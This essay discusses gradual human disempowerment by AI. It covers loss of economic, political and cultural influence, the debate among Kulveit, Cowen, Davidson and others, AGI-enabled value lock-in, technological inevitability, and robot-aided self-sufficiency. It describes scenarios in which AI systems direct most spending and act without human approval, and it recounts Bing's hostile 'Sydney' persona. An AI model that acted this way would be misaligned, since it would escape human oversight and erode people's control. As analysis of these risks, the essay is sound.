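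Labour has received about 60 per cent of America's national income for over a century. If AI does the work, people lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what firms produce. They might still get richer. Suppose people's spending doubles from 100 to 200 while AI systems come to direct another 1,800. People can buy twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but they account for only a tenth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

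In the past, when a destructive idea caused the community that adopted it to collapse, the idea usually disappeared too. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of an idea spreading partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

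For governments, the closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can pay less attention to its citizens because it needs less tax from them. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which covered much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. So a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes won't necessarily turn against them. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they don't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

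When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they can more easily lose it over the other two. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did to protect their sales. A government could tax AI profits and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares this kind of solution to a shell game. People expect the state to fix the economy, culture to hold the state accountable and economic power to shape culture, but AI weakens their influence over all three at once.

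The danger here is that the system can run without people while they still need it, whereas the usual worry about dependence is only that people can't manage without the system. If Ann relies on Ben for coats and he relies on her for bread, she has something to bargain with. Once Ben buys a machine that bakes, she loses that bargaining power, even if she bakes as well as ever. Practising old skills would therefore do little to prevent gradual disempowerment unless people could live on what they made.

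The change may begin before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still seem to be doing it.

### Were people ever in control?

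In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He saw no reason to think AI systems would unite against people either, since those in China and America seem unlikely to collude. He expected that many people would own AI and that checks and balances would last.

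The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the paper's argument doesn't require AI systems to collude, disobey or revolt. He thinks owners will let the systems act on their own, because an owner who insists on approving every decision will lose to one who doesn't.

The experience of Bolton's handloom weavers supports Mowshowitz on this point, since their wages collapsed without any conspiracy among the merchants. The weavers had never controlled the cloth trade either, but they still lost a great deal when demand for their work fell.

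Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, develops it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and the owners will be people unless the law lets AI systems own property. Competition gives owners good reason to let AI invest their money unsupervised, but no reason to give it away. Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would keep competing until they lost their own power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He thinks it much more likely that a few people would gain nearly all the power, or that AI would cause a disaster because it did not share human aims.

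Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people who lived on investments would rely more heavily on the state. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing. Kulveit also pointed out that power can become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. This example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, and knew they were losing it.

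It may matter little to most people whether a few humans keep control or AI systems take it. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so if wages disappeared, they would have almost no income of their own and very little influence in either case. A small group of human owners might share their wealth more willingly than AI systems would, but nothing would oblige them to.

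Davidson makes a good argument that handing decisions to AI isn't always a loss. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that reliably did what people wanted might govern better. Someone who hires a good accountant keeps control of their money because they can read the accounts and hire somebody else. Handing decisions to AI is much more dangerous if people can't take them back.

### Would anyone notice?

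Davidson also expects people to see gradual disempowerment coming and respond as it develops. *Memetic Capture* (2026) disputes this for culture, because culture shapes what people want. People can tell when they lose a job or a vote, but if AI changed their tastes, they might feel no loss and have no reason to resist. Elections and boycotts would then be poor protection.

This is the problem of adaptive preferences on a larger scale, and it is just as hard to test. A generation that prefers AI friends to human ones may have fallen for a clever product, or it may have tried both and liked the AI better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI accounts for, how much popular culture people still make and how complicated laws have become. These figures would measure how far people still took part, though not whether they were worse off.

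Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring humans to oversee important decisions, but a country that did either alone might fall behind its rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. An interruption would give people more time, but they could take work back from AI only if enough of them still knew how to do it.

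### Could one generation's decision last for ever?

In Arthur's model, lock-in means that new users all choose the same technology. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) applies the word to institutions and values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of mental work people do. The paper argues that AGI would make it possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. It does not claim that this would necessarily be good.

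Past regimes have ended because foreign armies invaded, subjects rebelled, rulers died, or new technologies and ideas favoured different values. AI could remove most of these causes. AI doesn't age, AI soldiers might never mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. A regime could also store its goals digitally and compare several copies to correct errors. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that a majority vote gives the wrong digit is about three in a million with three copies and one in a hundred million with five.

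However, preserving the words of a text doesn't preserve their meaning. American judges have the exact text of the 1787 constitution and still disagree about what it requires. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store the original AI system and restart it to ask what it would have decided. But somebody would have to explain the new circumstances to the system, and learning about them might change its goals, as new experiences often change people's.

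In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill answers the objection that the effects of today's decisions will fade over time. He thinks advanced AI could give people more control over the distant future and reduce the disruptions that have usually undone such control. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), he describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one.

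A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting two centuries. But if it halves that yearly risk every decade, it has about a two-in-three chance of never falling.

Power could also last if defence becomes much easier than attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how the first owners of distant star systems might then keep them indefinitely. MacAskill thinks the decisions may come soon. He puts the chance at more than one in three that AI will begin a runaway acceleration of its own progress within ten years.

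Some things might be worth making permanent, such as a ban on slavery. But if the governments of Europe had been able to make their values permanent in 1700, slavery would still be legal. People living under a permanent institution might have thousands of careers to choose from and be free to move wherever they liked, but they couldn't change the institution.

### Is the course of AI already set?

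Worrying about which decisions will last makes sense only if people can decide differently. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written* that people have little choice. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley and argues that people can delay full automation but not stop it. On this view, it makes little difference whether a company builds AI that helps workers or AI that replaces them.

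The history of invention gives this view some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. People in the Middle East, China and Mexico took up farming independently. Inventions seem to arrive once people have the knowledge and materials for them. But people then use them very differently, as people in Los Angeles and the Netherlands have done with the car.

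In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. The order matters because a town that gets safe cycle routes before most people own cars may never need as many roads. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency. Even if every factory will one day run without workers, people may still be able to decide who owns the factories.

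*Water Above the Ocean* largely agrees that technology shapes society. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation, which somebody has to pay for and control. But the essay objects that Mechanize argues at length that the outcome is fixed and hardly argues that it will be good. This is a serious gap, because if nobody can change the course of technology, nobody can correct a bad outcome.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the idea that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will overcome every obstacle. They find this belief among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.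 AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had earlier classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some obstacles by making drug trials faster and reforming the institutions that run them. This leaves people much more to decide than Mechanize thinks they can, such as which safety checks to keep and who should carry them out.

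People may have little control over a change even when it is slow. Parliament took three centuries to enclose the commons, and the families who lost their grazing had very little say at any point. Slow institutions give people time to choose, but people can use that time only if they have a vote or some other power.

### Robots on the smallholding

AI could also make leaving easier. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) writes mainly about the risk that AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

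Lindsey wants families and communities to provide more for themselves so that they depend less on both employers and the state. He doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be enough. It would let workers refuse a bad job, but it could turn the government into a "benevolent master" that might one day stop being benevolent. Pettit objects to the kindly slave-owner for the same reason. Lindsey also thinks self-sufficient communities would help everybody else recover from a disaster by keeping technical knowledge in many places. He doesn't suggest that the world could do without large-scale trade.

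AI and robots could strengthen Lindsey's case, though it doesn't depend on AI. A family that has never milked a cow could ask a downloaded model what to do, or leave the milking to a robot. This would make up for the lost skills that make self-sufficiency so hard today, as long as the family could keep the machines running.

They would still need land, and Britain has too little to give every household two hectares. If robots and greenhouses cut the land each household needs to a quarter of a hectare, all 28 million households would need 7 million hectares. That is less than half of Britain's farmland, but more than the 6 million or so hectares good enough for crops. So technology could let many more people leave Cohen's room, though probably not everyone. Land could also become too expensive if AI-run firms bid for it to build solar farms and data centres.

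They would need money too. Suppose a family's robots and solar panels cost £60,000 and last ten years, and that tax, medicine and spare parts cost another £6,000 a year. The family needs £12,000 a year in cash. At £20 an hour, that takes 600 hours of paid work. If competition from AI has driven pay down to £5 an hour, it takes 2,400 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Cheaper equipment would help, but even if it were free, the family would have to work 1,200 hours a year at the lower wage to pay for everything else.

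The law would also have to accommodate them. Planning rules would have to allow homes on small plots, and building codes would have to allow houses without mains services. Owners would need the right to repair their machines and run their own software. American farmers have fought the tractor maker John Deere for years over faults that only its dealers had the software to fix, and in 2023 Colorado passed a law to give farmers the tools and information they needed to make repairs.

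A village could do most of this more easily than a single family. It could share a robot that each household needed for only a few days a month, keep spare parts and pay one person to learn to repair it. But the motors and chips would still come from far away, so the village would be independent only as long as its spares lasted.

### What should later generations inherit?

Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should have no power over the living. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used life expectancy tables to calculate that most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living benefit from what the dead built and may fairly owe something in return, and that nobody could plan for the future if all the laws were about to lapse.

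No generation can pass on every option to the next. When landowners drained the English fens in the seventeenth century, they created some of the country's best farmland but took away a living from people who caught fish and wildfowl. The economist Robert Solow argued in 1991 that we owe future people the capacity to be as well off as we are, not any particular thing. That standard is sensible for coal or copper, but a society could meet it by replacing every other way of life with an excellent AI service, which would leave people as exposed as Kate.

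Skills are easier to pass on than ways of life, because a few people can preserve them for everyone. Paying 1,200 net-makers £30,000 a year each to practise and teach would cost a country of 60 million people 60p per person a year. Spending that much would be cheap insurance for a skill like growing food without computers, but hardly worth it for every old trade.

The strongest case is for preserving future people's power to decide, because they will know better than people today what they want. But they can use that power only if they have a workable alternative, so some skills have to be preserved with it. For example, a parliament that votes to take welfare decisions back from an AI system will achieve little if no official remembers how to make them.

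Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. These are close to Jefferson's idea, and would avoid most of Madison's objection if they were used only for decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, a law could let AI run part of the welfare system for ten years and require a new vote to continue. It could also require the department to keep enough trained staff to take over.

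Every generation inherits a world it did not choose, so later people can't reasonably complain just because nobody asked them. Swedes born in 1970 inherited a rule to drive on the right, just as their parents had inherited one to drive on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters had opposed the change. But the younger Swedes also inherited a parliament that could change the rule again, and they would have had a real complaint if their parents had made that impossible.

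The freedom of future people limits what the living may do with their own power. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. The argument is stronger when one generation gives up the freedom of the next, because the people who lose it did not make the choice. Voters may therefore hand as many decisions to AI as they like, as long as later generations can take those decisions back.
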